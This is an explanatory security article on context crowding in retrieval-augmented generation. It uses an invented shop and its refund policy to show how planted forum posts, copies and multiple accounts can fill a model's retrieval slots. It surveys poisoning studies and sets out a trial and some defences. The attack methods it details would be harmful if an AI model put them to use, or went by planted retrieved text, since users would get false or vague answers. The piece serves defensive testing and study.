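# Limiting how much of a retrieval-augmented model's context any one party can fill

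## How retrieved text fills a model's context, and how it can be crowded

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a technique for having a language model answer from documents that played no part in its training. When a question comes in, software searches a collection of documents, copies the most relevant pieces into the model's prompt beside the question, and leaves the model to write an answer from them. The usual example, and the one in OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, is a company chatbot that answers questions about company documents. (OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes security guidance; the AI Exchange is its open reference work on AI.)

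Operators limit how much of the prompt retrieved text can take up, because models have a maximum input length, operators pay for input by the token (a word or piece of a word), and long prompts slow the answer down. This limit is the context budget. Everyone who can add text to the collection competes with the operator's own documents for that space. Designers can choose how much of it any one party may fill, but a plain RAG system by default lets each party fill as much as the ranking allows.

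### From document to prompt

Before anyone asks a question, the operator gathers documents (manuals, support tickets, wiki pages, forum threads) and splits them into chunks, pieces that the system indexes and retrieves as one unit. NLJUG's *What is RAG, and How to Secure It*, a guide from the Dutch Java users' group, describes several ways to split. Fixed-length chunking cuts at a set interval, such as every 500 tokens, even in the middle of a thought. Structure-aware chunking cuts at paragraphs or headings. A sliding window makes overlapping chunks to preserve context across the cuts. The overlap can put the same sentence in the index several times, as the security-training company 8kSec points out, so a system can produce repeats without an attacker.

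An encoder, itself a small model, then turns each chunk into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Texts about similar things get similar lists. When a question arrives, the same encoder turns the question into an embedding too, and the retriever looks for the chunks whose numbers lie closest. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on RAG and defences against them, write this step as

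R(q, D) = Top-k of σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ)), for i = 1, …, N

Here q is the question, D is the collection of N chunks ("documents" in the survey), E is the encoder, and σ is a measure of similarity, such as the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. The retriever scores every chunk and keeps the k with the highest scores.

Many systems then run a reranker, a slower model that reads the question and a chunk together instead of comparing two ready-made lists of numbers. Because it is slow, it processes only the chunks the retriever has already found, and it sorts them into a better order to produce the candidate list. The software takes chunks from the top of that list until every slot, or place for one chunk in the prompt, is full. Five or ten slots is typical, according to a course page by 0x4d31. Finally, the reader model, which is the language model that writes the answer, receives the question,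 the chunks and the operator's standing instructions.

Most of the problem comes from the scoring formula, in which a chunk's score depends only on the question and that chunk. The score doesn't fall when an identical chunk has already scored well, and the formula has no term for who wrote the text or how much of the budget it will use. Rerankers commonly score chunk by chunk too, so they don't fix this. Because k is fixed, every chunk that gets in keeps another one out. A genuine chunk that would rank r-th in a clean collection stays in the prompt only if r + h ≤ k, where h is the number of hostile chunks that score above it.

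### What the attacker can do

A hostile chunk is one that somebody has placed in the collection to change or block an answer. The attacker can only add text, and cannot tamper with the operator's instructions, the encoder, the index or the reader model.

Adding text to a collection takes little access, and many people have it. OWASP AI Exchange lists shared drives, ticketing systems, public wikis and crawled web pages as ways in, and notes that the attacker never has to query the system. Ask Astro, an open-source question-answering assistant examined by the security firm Trail of Bits, indexes GitHub issues and Stack Overflow threads, where almost anyone can write. Trail of Bits' *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app* (2024) reports four security issues, with poisoned chatbot output among the possible results. The outside text is included on purpose, because user threads hold answers that the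 official manual lacks. Indexing only in-house text would make such an assistant much less useful.

Tran and colleagues distinguish attackers who can inspect the retriever from those who can only observe it from outside. This difference in knowledge affects how high an attacker's chunk can rank. Attackers also differ in patience, and a patient one can open several forum accounts.

An attacker who can write directly to the index, or forge the field that records where a chunk came from, is stronger than one who can only plant documents. OWASP AI Exchange treats both actions as forms of tampering separate from planting. The distinction matters when limiting text by its source, because someone who can relabel a forum post as company policy can bypass any limit that relies on the label.

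### A shop with a 30-day refund period

Take an invented online shop. Its assistant answers customers from the refund policy, the help centre and the customer forum, and it has 10 slots of 400 tokens each, so 4,000 tokens in all. The official refund period is 30 days. An attacker would like the assistant to tell customers 90, perhaps in order to wave the answer at the returns desk later. The attacker runs two forum accounts, A and B, and has written seven posts with them. A customer now asks how long they have to get a refund, and the retriever and reranker return 17 candidates:

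| Rank | Chunk | Source | Refund period given | In the plain top 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | Forum account A (attacker) | 90 days | Yes |
| 2 | A2 | Forum account A (attacker) | 90 days, copy of A1 | Yes |
| 3 | A3 | Forum account A (attacker) | 90 days, copy of A1 | Yes |
| 4 | H1 | Help centre | 30 days | Yes |
| 5 | A4 | Forum account A (attacker) | 90 days, reworded | Yes |
| 6 | B1 | Forum account B (attacker) | 90 days, reworded | Yes |
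| 7 | A5 | Forum account A (attacker) | 90 days, reworded | Yes |
| 8 | H2 | Help centre | 30 days | Yes |
| 9 | F1 | Honest forum user | None | Yes |
| 10 | F2 | Second honest forum user | None | Yes |
| 11 | P1 | Refund policy | 30 days | No |
| 12 | B2 | Forum account B (attacker) | 90 days, reworded | No |
| 13 | H3 | Help centre | None | No |
| 14 | P2 | Refund policy | None | No |
| 15 | F3 | Third honest forum user | None | No |
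| 16 | H4 | Help centre | None | No |
| 17 | H5 | Help centre | None | No |

Of the ten chunks that reach the prompt, six are hostile, two come from the help centre, and two come from honest customers who discuss refunds without giving a period. None come from the refund policy. P1, the chunk that contains the rule, misses by one place.

Without the seven hostile posts, exactly ten candidates remain, so all of them fit, and P1 ranks fifth. Six hostile chunks rank above P1 and push it down to eleventh. With one fewer above it, the policy would have kept the last slot. The attacker didn't have to outrank the policy by much or understand anything about it.

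### Four ways to crowd

The simplest way to crowd the context is to write many chunks. Account A has five posts on the same subject, and the retriever scores each one separately, so each can take a slot.

An attacker can also crowd the context with long chunks. The shop's 400-token slots prevent this, but many other designs might not. If the shop set only the overall budget of 4,000 tokens, and a 3,000-token forum post came first, only two 400-token chunks would still fit. Counting chunks per author would not reveal the problem, because the attacker would have only one.

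Copying takes less effort than either. A2 and A3 repeat A1 word for word, so they get the same similarity score and rank right beside it. The attacker needs to find only one text that ranks well. A near-duplicate with a word or two changed ranks almost as well. Texts such as A4 and B1, which make the same claim in different words, take more effort to write but are much harder to recognise as repeats.

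The last way is to pose as several people. B1 and B2 come from what appears to be another customer, so software that counts by account would count two independent supporters of the 90-day claim. A patient attacker could raise that count to twenty by using more accounts.

Distinguishing these kinds of crowding matters because a limit on one tends not to stop another. Deleting exact copies removes A2 and A3 but leaves five hostile posts. A limit per account doesn't stop an attacker from posting from another account. Real attackers can also combine these methods, as this one does. Crowding can also happen without an attack, as when a help centre prints the same holiday notice on forty pages and the notice fills ten slots.

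### Two kinds of harm

Crowding can push the policy out of the prompt altogether, as happens to P1. The reader model can then draw only on the rest of the prompt and its training, and according to 8kSec, it treats the retrieved chunks as ground truth. The customer may well get a fluent 90-day answer, with citations to forum posts that do give that figure.

The attacker doesn't need a false claim for this. Many posts that only ask about the refund period, in wording close to what customers type, could fill the slots. The assistant would then have no rule to report, and a check for false statements would find none.

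Crowding can also leave the rule in the prompt but outnumbered. In this case, the shop's assistant gets the 30-day figure from H1 and H2, alongside six chunks that give 90 days. Its answer then depends on how the reader model weighs conflicting text. Tran and colleagues remark that attacks tuned to one question may weaken as the system retrieves more clean evidence, which suggests that the proportion of clean text matters, not only its presence. They mention this in passing and give no figure, so it is only a hint about the size of the problem.

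An engineer can detect the first kind of failure without running the reader model, by checking whether P1 is in the prompt, but outnumbering shows up only in the model's answers. The two failures also need different fixes. If P1 replaces F2 in the tenth slot, the policy is no longer absent, but the count is still six against three.

### How crowding differs from a hidden instruction

Most public discussion of hostile text in RAG systems concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document and the model follows it as if it came from the operator. In the shop example, this would be a forum post that tells the assistant to disregard everything else and answer "90 days". Tran and colleagues distinguish between planted documents that serve as misleading evidence and those that carry an instruction.

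A hidden instruction needs only one slot if it works, but it relies on the reader model confusing data with commands, and defenders can look for text that reads like a command. A1 contains no such text. In it, a customer claims that refunds run for 90 days, which is the kind of claim customers make on forums, and any one of the seven posts would look like an honest mistake. A filter that catches every hidden instruction could therefore pass all seven, which get their influence from filling six of the ten slots.

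Conversely, a limit on how many slots one party fills won't stop an instruction that needs only one slot. 0x4d31 warns that influence over even one retrieved chunk can be enough to influence the output. This also applies to false claims. If A1 were the only chunk in the prompt that gave a refund period, the assistant would probably repeat it. Limiting an attacker's share reduces what they can do by volume, but the text they still get in may be false or harmful.

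### Where OWASP's guidance places the risk

No OWASP category has crowding as its title, and a reviewer who works from the lists has to assemble it from several entries.

The best-known list is the Top 10 for LLM Applications, whose current edition OWASP (2026) released on 3 August. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* lists prompt injection first, data and model poisoning fifth, and vector and embedding weaknesses, the entry about RAG pipelines, ninth. In the previous edition, OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* described flaws in how systems generate, store or retrieve embeddings, which let someone inject harmful content or manipulate the output. The security vendor Invicti reports that the entry dropped one place in 2026 with its scope unchanged. Crowding fits this entry reasonably well, since a ranking that one party can fill is a weakness in retrieval.

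Ninth place on OWASP's list shouldn't be very reassuring. The order rests mainly on a community vote, which Invicti says OWASP checked this time against 6,639 classifiable incidents. Prompt injection kept first place, even though Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports relatively few recorded incidents. Rank is therefore a poor guide to how often a risk occurs, and it has no bearing on whether a particular shop indexes its forum.

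OWASP's separate list for agents, systems that plan and act over many steps, has an entry called Memory and Context Poisoning, numbered ASI06. Its co-lead, who wrote OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), sees the core issue as an agent carrying untrusted input into later work. The shop's assistant has no memory of that kind, but the summary in Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* also puts poisoned RAG stores and context windows under ASI06. Zealynx's *OWASP ASI06 Explained* comes closest to naming the problem. It lists "context-window saturation", in which attacker content displaces legitimate content, as one of three main attack routes. Zealynx is an auditing firm and the phrase is its own interpretation, so citing it as OWASP's definition would be a mistake.

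The AI Exchange has the fullest treatment of RAG. It classes attacks like the shop's seven posts as data poisoning of the retrieval corpus, in which someone with write access to a source adds documents to bias what the system retrieves and presents as fact. It treats oversized documents as a form of resource exhaustion, a threat to availability, but the 3,000-token forum post leaves the assistant running at normal speed and pushes the policy out of its context. The Exchange also holds that RAG needs no control category of its own. That may be right for classification, but a reviewer could check every threat on its RAG page without asking how many slots a single forum account can fill. The practical course is to list crowding under corpus poisoning in the risk register and include that question in the entry.

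## Estimating how many slots an attacker can win

An operator can measure how many slots one forum account could fill by listing every route by which outsiders can get text into the collection, counting the chunks that one submission produces, and running a trial with harmless test posts. The list and the count give an upper limit, and the trial shows how close the test posts come to it once the system ranks them. An engineer's test posts will usually rank worse than a practised attacker's, so it helps to compare the result with published attacks.

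### Who can write to the collection

The estimate starts with the code that loads documents, because everything it fetches ends up in the index, including sources nobody remembers adding. Ask Astro, the assistant that Trail of Bits audited, has a typical mix of sources. Besides the GitHub issues and Stack Overflow threads, it loads official documentation, the vendor's blog and the source code of components that users submit to the vendor's registry. The user-submitted code is easy to overlook because the vendor owns the registry, which makes the code look like in-house text.

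For each route, the reviewer should note who can write, how many submissions one person can make, how often the software collects new text, and what happens in the index when someone deletes the original. The most severe finding in the audit involved deletion. An attacker with several fake accounts could post a whole discussion just before Ask Astro collected new text and delete it just afterwards. Moderators would find nothing on the forum, but the discussion would stay in the index because the software never checked whether its sources still existed. The reviewer should therefore count posts in the index, since a count on the live forum would miss the deleted ones.

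Filters belong on the list too. Ask Astro skipped Stack Overflow answers with a score of zero or lower, so an answer needed only one upvote to be included. Otherwise, it gave community text as much authority as the official documentation.

The audit also found that one submission could pass for several. Ask Astro stored each GitHub issue and its comments as one string of text, with plain headings for the title, date and author. A commenter could imitate those headings to make a single comment look like a separate thread with official authors. Forging a chunk's origin normally requires access to the index, but here anyone who could comment on an issue could do it. The project has since fixed the bug. Trail of Bits doesn't report anyone exploiting these openings, so the audit is evidence that they exist in working software, but not of how often attackers use them.

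In the shop, the policy team writes the refund policy, support staff write the help centre, and anyone with an email address can write on the forum. Outsiders therefore have one route into the index, the forum, where they can open any number of accounts. If the help centre let readers comment under its articles, and the software indexed each page whole, outsiders would have a second route, and the chunks containing their comments would be labelled as help centre content.

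### How many chunks one submission yields

With fixed-length chunking, the number of chunks follows from three lengths. A document of L tokens, which the software cuts into chunks of c tokens with an overlap of o tokens between neighbours, gives

n = ⌈(L − o) / (c − o)⌉

chunks, where the brackets mean rounding up and L is longer than one chunk. Take a forum post of 3,000 tokens and the shop's 400-token chunks. Without overlap the post becomes 8 chunks. With an overlap of 100 tokens it becomes 10, and with an overlap of 200 it becomes 14. If every part of the post is about refunds, one post from one account could in principle fill all ten slots, so a rule about posts per account would miss it.

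Overlap also repeats text. On average, each token appears in c / (c − o) chunks, which is 1.33 at an overlap of 100 and 2 at an overlap of 200. With an overlap of 200, nearly every sentence in the middle of a long post is in the index twice, and a sentence that matches the question well can bring both of its chunks into the prompt. The refund policy is doubled too, but the policy team doesn't write to win slots, while the attacker can choose a post's length to take advantage of the doubling.

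The formula fails for splitters that cut at headings or paragraphs, because the number of chunks then depends on the writer's formatting. The safest method is to write the longest post the forum accepts, with as many headings as it allows, run it through the real splitter, and count the chunks. Multiplying that count by the number of posts per account and accounts per person gives the most slots one person can fill. If registration is open, one person can create any number of accounts, so the only limit is the total number of slots.

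### Why a handful of documents is enough

A few hostile posts can matter even in a collection of millions, because a hostile chunk competes only with the few genuine chunks that are close to the same question. Even if the shop added a million chunks about shoe sizes, six hostile posts would still be enough to push P1 out.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) is the standard demonstration. The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, then adds five short texts to the collection. Each text has one part that helps it rank for the question and another, of about 30 words, that supports the wrong answer. The attacker can't read the collection or use the reader model, and in the harder version of the test knows nothing about the retriever.

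They tried this on 100 factual questions from each of three standard question sets, with five slots in the prompt. The attack success rate is the share of test questions on which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer. On Natural Questions, whose collection holds 2,681,468 texts from Wikipedia, the rate was 97% with Google's PaLM 2 as the reader model. It was still 95% with a larger collection they built from Wikipedia, which holds 21,015,324 texts.

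The most important measure for crowding is the hostile share of the retrieved texts, which averaged 96%, or 4.8 slots out of five. The attacker had planted exactly as many texts as there were slots, so the reader model had almost no other text to use. When the number of hostile texts among the five was varied, the success rate rose with that number and became very high once more than three were hostile. It fell when the system retrieved more texts than the attacker had planted. Knowing the retriever's internals raised the hostile share on this question set from 96% to 100% but did not change the success rate, so an operator gains little by keeping the choice of retriever secret.

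The 97% figure counts an attack as successful if the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the output. When people checked the answers, the figure for GPT-4 fell from 97% to 92%. The reader models are also old by now. All the questions had short factual answers, though so do some everyday questions, such as "How long do I have to get a refund?"

In one comparison attack, Zou and colleagues planted texts that only repeated the question and made no claim. These texts produced the attacker's answer 3% of the time, which counts as a failure. But they filled every slot, which is all an attacker needs to block the shop's 30-day rule. The attack success rate doesn't measure this harm, so an estimate should count slots first.

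A larger collection gives some protection, but not enough to rely on. In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) measured the effect of collection size directly, using a different attack that plants one document per question. In a collection of 100,000 passages, the planted document reached the top ten for 86.4% of questions. In a collection of 21 million, 210 times as large, it still did so for 74.2%, although planted documents' share of the collection had fallen from 3.45% to 0.016%. The attack's success rate fell further, from 59.8% to 41.5%, perhaps because a larger collection supplies better genuine text to appear alongside the planted document.

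Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions that their hostile texts did not target, and the retriever returned those texts for only 0.3% of them. In the version where the attacker didn't know the retriever, the texts changed none of the answers. An operator who tests the assistant with random questions will therefore almost certainly miss the attack, so the test has to use questions whose answers somebody would want to corrupt.

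### Whether hostile chunks survive chunking and reranking

Zou and colleagues added their texts to the collection as ready-made passages, and their main system had no reranker. A working system would split the texts and then rerank them. Two studies from 2026 tested whether hostile text survives these steps, and their results seem at first to disagree.

*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests four attacks with and without these steps. The figures below are success rates on Natural Questions with GPT-4o as the reader model.

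| Attack | Retriever only | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88.2% | 13.3% |
| RAG Paradox | 90.2% | 15.1% |
| Joint-GCG | 94.3% | 32.2% |
| The researchers' own, adapted to both steps | 92.8% | 92.2% |

They give two reasons why the older attacks collapsed. The first is that splitting a text can separate the part that ranks well from the part that carries the claim. To measure this, they divided the best chunk's similarity to the question by the whole document's similarity. At the smallest chunk size, PoisonedRAG's texts had a median ratio of 0.32, well below the 0.70 needed for the reranker to promote a chunk reliably. The second is that rerankers score a passage highly when it answers the question on its own, which text tuned for a retriever often doesn't do. The adapted attack uses passages that make sense alone wherever the text is split.

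The middle rows are less reassuring than they look, because the chunks in this study were tiny. They ran from 128 to 512 characters, or very roughly 20 to 85 words, whereas one of the shop's 400-token chunks holds around 300 words. A forum post that the study's splitter would divide into several chunks would enter the shop's index whole. The exact figures also call for some caution, because the paper is inconsistent about which part of the adapted attack matters most. In the text, it is the part aimed at the reranker, but in the table, removing the part that keeps each chunk coherent causes a larger loss.

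Qian found a much smaller effect. Adding a reranker cut the share of questions with the hostile document in the top ten from 84.6% to 73.2%, and cut the attack's success rate from 57.5% to 46.8%. A larger reranker brought the top-ten share down to 68.4%. Combining embeddings with keyword search, and then reranking, gave a top-ten share of 67.3% and a success rate of 41.5%. When Qian adapted the attack to the smaller reranker, the two figures recovered to 79.4% and 51.2%. Preparing each document then took 42 minutes instead of 15, which won't deter an attacker who needs only a few documents.

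The two studies' results are consistent, given the hostile texts each one used. Qian's attack starts from a genuine passage on the subject and keeps it fluent, so a reranker is less likely to rank it low. In Nie and colleagues' study, the older attacks were clumsier, but the adapted one was not. Reranking is useful for removing text that matches a question without answering it, but posts like A1 and B1 don't need any tuning to pass. A customer who writes that refunds run for 90 days has answered the question in one plain sentence. The shop would be prudent to assume that the reranker removes none of the attacker's slots until a trial shows otherwise.

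Qian's study also suggests how much of PoisonedRAG's success came from the number of documents it planted. With one document per question instead of five, the same attack scored 64.3% when any mention of the wrong answer counted, and 48.2% when GPT-4 judged whether the system had endorsed it. The collection and the reader model also differed, so we can't attribute the whole drop from 97% to using fewer documents. A single document can still do harm, and some successors to *PoisonedRAG* are designed for that limit, including the attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025).

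### What retrievers score highly

Ranking well doesn't always take skill, because retrievers have biases that happen to favor forum posts. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, isolated these biases with pairs of documents that differed in only one respect. For each bias, they built 250 questions, scored both documents in every pair, and tested whether the average difference in scores was larger than chance would produce.

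Both documents in these pairs contained the answer, but the retrievers consistently scored one higher. A single sentence with the answer scored higher than the same sentence followed by the rest of its article, probably because an encoder compresses a whole chunk into one list of numbers, so unrelated sentences dilute the one that matters. Documents also scored higher when the answer came at the start rather than the end, and when they used the exact name in the question rather than another form of it. Repeating the name helped too, but less than the other three factors.

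The researchers then combined these effects. One short document named the subject at the start and repeatedly, but did not contain the answer. The other contained the answer in the middle of eight unrelated sentences. The eight retrievers chose the document with the answer only 0.4% to 8.0% of the time. When the researchers put a false answer into the short document, the retrievers chose it every time, and GPT-4o models given that document did worse than with no document.

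This test is deliberately harsh, since few real documents bury their one useful sentence among eight about something else, but policies come closer than most. A refund policy might open with definitions, call a refund a "reimbursement of the purchase price", and give the 30 days in its fourth paragraph. A forum post has "refund" in its first line and ends three lines later. That difference could explain why P1 ranked below ordinary customers' posts even before the attack. The shop can therefore improve P1's rank legitimately by giving the rule its own short chunk that opens with the words customers use. If P1 ranked second in the clean collection instead of fifth, the attacker would need to place nine chunks above it instead of six.

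### Planting marked documents

The ceiling and the published attacks leave a wide range for the number of slots an attacker could win, and only a trial on the system itself will narrow it. The trial should run on a test copy so that no customer reads the planted text.

1. Choose the questions on which a wrong answer would cost something, and write each one in several phrasings.
2. Open ordinary user accounts and post short texts on the same subjects. Each should contain a made-up code word and no false claim, for example a remark that the writer had a question about refunds and found the staff helpful. The code word should be short, because a long nonsense string changes the embedding.
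3. Let the normal loading software collect the posts. Pasting chunks straight into the index would skip the splitter and the filters.
4. Ask every question. After the retriever, after the reranker and in the final prompt, count the chunks with a code word and note the rank of the core policy, meaning the text that the operator needs the model to follow.
5. Add posts and repeat, until the policy drops out or further posts stop gaining slots.

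Suppose the shop does this, and its marked posts happen to rank where the attacker's would. For the refund question it would record the following:

| Marked posts planted | Slots they take | Rank of P1 | P1 in the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | Yes |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | Yes, in the last slot |
| 6 | 6 | 11 | No |
| 7 | 6 | 11 | No |

The seventh post wins no slot because it ranks below P1 and outside the top ten. An attacker could still win more than six slots, because an exact copy ranks right beside its original. Posting the best of these texts ten times would take all ten slots. The row with a single post is therefore the most informative. If one marked post can outrank the policy, the number of slots depends only on how many copies the write paths let in.

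A low count may understate how many slots a skilled attacker could win. Zou and colleagues tested their hostile texts without the part that helps them rank, leaving something like an ordinary post that makes a false claim. On Natural Questions, these plain texts filled 48% of the slots, compared with 96% for the full version. On MS MARCO, a set of web search questions, the figures were 36% and 89%. On HotpotQA, where questions combine several facts, the two versions filled almost equal shares. If plain marked posts win four of the shop's ten slots, an attacker who optimizes posts for ranking might win anywhere from four to all ten.

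An attacker has to guess what customers will type, but can still win most of the slots without matching the exact wording. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the questions, the share of slots filled with planted text fell from 96% to 83% on Natural Questions and from 89% to 70% on MS MARCO, and did not fall on HotpotQA. Some systems also reword questions themselves. Ask Astro has a model write two alternative versions of every question and searches with them, which gives a planted chunk more chances to match. A trial that sends one phrasing straight to the retriever would miss this, so trials should run through the whole assistant.

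Finally, the tester should delete the marked posts from the forum, let the loading software run again, and repeat the questions. If the code words still come back, deleting a hostile post from the forum won't keep it out of the prompt, and someone will have to delete it from the index by hand.

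## Choosing how many chunks to admit and how long they may be

A trial with marked posts shows how many slots outsiders can fill under the current settings. The operator can then change how many chunks the retriever fetches, how many of those reach the prompt, and how many tokens each may use. These limits are easy to implement because nobody has to judge who wrote a chunk or whether it is true. But that also means they apply equally to the refund policy and a forum post, and no setting will keep a persistent attacker out.

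### Fetching more candidates than there are slots

Simple systems often fetch only as many chunks as they plan to put in the prompt, so when a filter removes some, there are none to replace them. If the shop fetches ten chunks and deletes the attacker's A2 and A3 as copies, eight remain, and the policy chunk, P1, is missing because it ranked eleventh. If the shop fetches all 17 candidates before filtering, deleting the two copies moves P1 up to ninth, and it is among the ten chunks that go in the prompt.

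The number of candidates, N, should therefore be larger than the number of slots, k. The system in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) fetches the top N texts, removes those that look hostile, and passes the best k remaining texts to the reader model. If k or fewer remain, it passes them all. If none remain, it fetches a larger set, for example 2N, and filters again.

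It would be safer to fetch again whenever fewer than k chunks survive the filters. Under the published rule, if a hostile text is the only one that passes, it becomes the model's entire context.

One of their filters rejects texts that match the question unusually closely, using a threshold taken from a random sample of the whole collection. Read literally, that would leave the list almost empty, because the retriever has already picked the closest matches out of millions of texts. An operator who wants such a filter should set the threshold from chunks that ordinary questions retrieve.

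The number of spare candidates needed depends on the attack. If the policy would rank r without hostile chunks, and h hostile chunks rank above it, the retriever finds it only if r + h ≤ N, where N is the number of candidates fetched. In the shop, r is 5, so fetching 17 candidates still includes P1 when up to twelve hostile chunks rank above it. An attacker who posts thirteen copies of A1 pushes P1 off the candidate list, and no later filter can bring it back. Spare candidates never reach the reader model and add only some retrieval and reranking time, so fetching 50 or 100 is usually practical.

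Hosted retrieval services may not let developers choose how many chunks to admit. Roy_Naquin, in *Investigating undocumented File Search retrieval limits that cap grounding at ~5 chunks*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes tests of the File Search tool in the Gemini API. In three logged tests, the tool returned five chunks from about three documents each time. Restricting the search to chosen papers changed which chunks came back but not how many. These are one user's observations, and the service may have changed since.

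One of the logs also shows crowding without an attacker. The question was how the work of four authors was related, and the collection held papers by all of them. Two papers by one of them, Herbert Simon, took four of the five slots. Two of the other authors got none, and the model wrote about them anyway, apparently from its training. If a service returns five chunks and the prompt has five slots, a filter can only remove text. Before relying on any filter, the operator should check whether the service lets them set the number of results, and then count how many it actually returns.

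### How the number of slots changes an attacker's share

Suppose an attacker has m chunks that outrank everything else on a question, and the prompt has k slots. The hostile share of the slots is

share = min(m, k) / k

| Slots | 1 hostile chunk | 5 hostile chunks | 20 hostile chunks | 50 hostile chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 5% | 25% | 100% | 100% |
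| 50 | 2% | 10% | 40% | 100% |

Extra slots go to genuine text only after the attacker has run out of chunks. If the attacker has five chunks, going from 10 slots to 20 halves the share of slots they fill, but if the attacker has fifty, all ten extra slots go to hostile chunks.

The formula is slightly pessimistic because some genuine chunks usually rank among the hostile ones. For the shop's seven posts and ten slots, it gives 70%, but the real figure is 60% because B2 ranks twelfth.

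Suppose the shop only adds slots. An eleventh slot admits P1, and the hostile share falls from 60% to 55%. With 17 slots every candidate gets in, and the share falls to 41%. But seven of the 17 chunks don't give a refund period. Of the ten that do, seven give 90 days and three give 30. With the original ten slots the count was six to two, so the seven extra slots barely change the evidence about the refund period.

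Adding more slots wouldn't change the balance further, because the shop has only ten genuine chunks about refunds. After those, the retriever would fill the prompt with text about shipping and shoe sizes. That text would keep lowering the hostile share of the prompt, but the count would stay at seven against three.

Keeping up with the attacker also takes the shop far more work than it takes the attacker to add posts. If the attacker doubles the number of posts to 14, the shop needs 35 slots to keep the hostile share at 40%. The shop then has to retrieve 14,000 tokens of text instead of 4,000 for every customer question, while the attacker only has to write seven more forum posts once.

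A larger k does help if something else limits m. If a separate rule let forum accounts fill no more than two slots in total, the hostile share would be at most 20% with ten slots and 10% with twenty, however many posts the attacker wrote.

### Dilution in experiments

Share matters only through its effect on answers, and a small share can have a large effect. Zou and colleagues kept the number of retrieved texts at five and varied how many of them were hostile. These are the attack success rates when the attacker had no knowledge of the retriever:

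| Hostile texts out of five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

An attacker doesn't need a majority of the chunks. When two of the five texts were hostile, the model gave the wrong answer to about two thirds of the questions or more. The other three were whatever the retriever ranked next, and they may not have contained the right answer. The harmless chunks in a real prompt may not contain it either, as the shop's neutral chunks show, so keeping the hostile share just below half would be a poor target.

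Zou and colleagues also tried dilution as a defence, and it partly worked. With five hostile texts among 50 retrieved, the attack succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions, compared with 99% when the system retrieved five. The rate at 50 rose again when they planted more hostile texts, which is consistent with the slot formula.

Cheng and colleagues argue mathematically for a more hopeful view. They assume that the reader model answers correctly whenever more than half of its texts are genuine. If fewer than half of the texts are hostile after filtering, the chance of a correct answer approaches certainty as k grows. Their estimate of the hostile fraction is weak because it starts from the hostile share of the whole collection, as if the retriever drew texts at random. With five hostile texts among 2.7 million, a retrieved text would have about a one in 500,000 chance of being hostile, but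 the five that Zou and colleagues planted filled nearly every slot. Their assumption that a genuine majority ensures a correct answer is also doubtful, given the attack success rates with one or two hostile texts.

Dilution can also fail completely. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested an attack meant to make answers vague instead of wrong. The attacker plants one document per question, which opens with the question, gives relevant background, and then suggests that the sources conflict or that the matter is unsettled. A model trained to be careful responds by hedging. In the shop, a post could say that the refund period has changed several times and that staff give different answers, and the assistant might then tell customers that it depends.

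The researchers counted an attack as successful if another language model, scoring how useful each answer was, placed it in a range for fluent but uninformative replies. On Natural Questions they varied the number of retrieved documents from 4 to 10, which cut the hostile share from 25% to 10%:

| Reader model | 4 documents | 6 documents | 8 documents | 10 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96.7% | 96.7% | 97.8% | 98.9% |
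| Llama 2 13B | 93.5% | 95.7% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 86.7% | 90.0% | 92.2% |

Success didn't fall for any of the models, and for Mistral it rose by almost seven points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models still pay more attention to the hostile document than to the others. A simpler possibility is that one more source doesn't contradict a claim that sources disagree, whereas more genuine text can outweigh a false refund period, which competes with the true one.

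These models are small and several years old, and the comparison has no attack-free figure for each number of documents, so some of the rise could come from small models giving vaguer answers as their prompts get longer. Even allowing for that, ten documents gave no more protection than four. Raising k to protect against false claims may not also protect against vague answers.

### What extra chunks do to ordinary answers

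Most questions come from honest customers and retrieve nothing hostile, so the number of chunks has to suit those questions first. In *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) tested different numbers of chunks without any attack. They gave 11 models 1,500 factual questions, with 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100 chunks of Wikipedia for each. Another language model judged the answers against reference answers.

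For most models, average accuracy generally rose with more chunks. The researchers conclude that an operator with enough budget can keep adding documents until they fill the model's input.

The average doesn't show losses on individual questions. For each question and each number of chunks, Cao and colleagues checked whether the answer was at least as good as with every smaller number. All the models passed this check more than 80% of the time, and the best passed more than 90%. In the remaining cases, the model did worse than it had with fewer chunks. The shop could therefore get worse answers about refunds by admitting more chunks, even if the average improved.

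Their advice to keep adding documents also assumes that nobody is trying to corrupt the collection, and they say that deliberate corruption is outside their study. When the chunks exceeded a model's input limit, their software dropped the lowest-ranked ones first. This is a sensible default for Wikipedia, but in the shop it would drop P1 before any of the six hostile posts ranked above it.

Wang, Ren and colleagues argue in *BEE-RAG* that ordinary RAG systems often get worse as the context grows because the model's attention spreads more thinly. A language model gives each earlier token an attention weight, and the weights add up to one, so adding text can leave less weight for the passage that matters.

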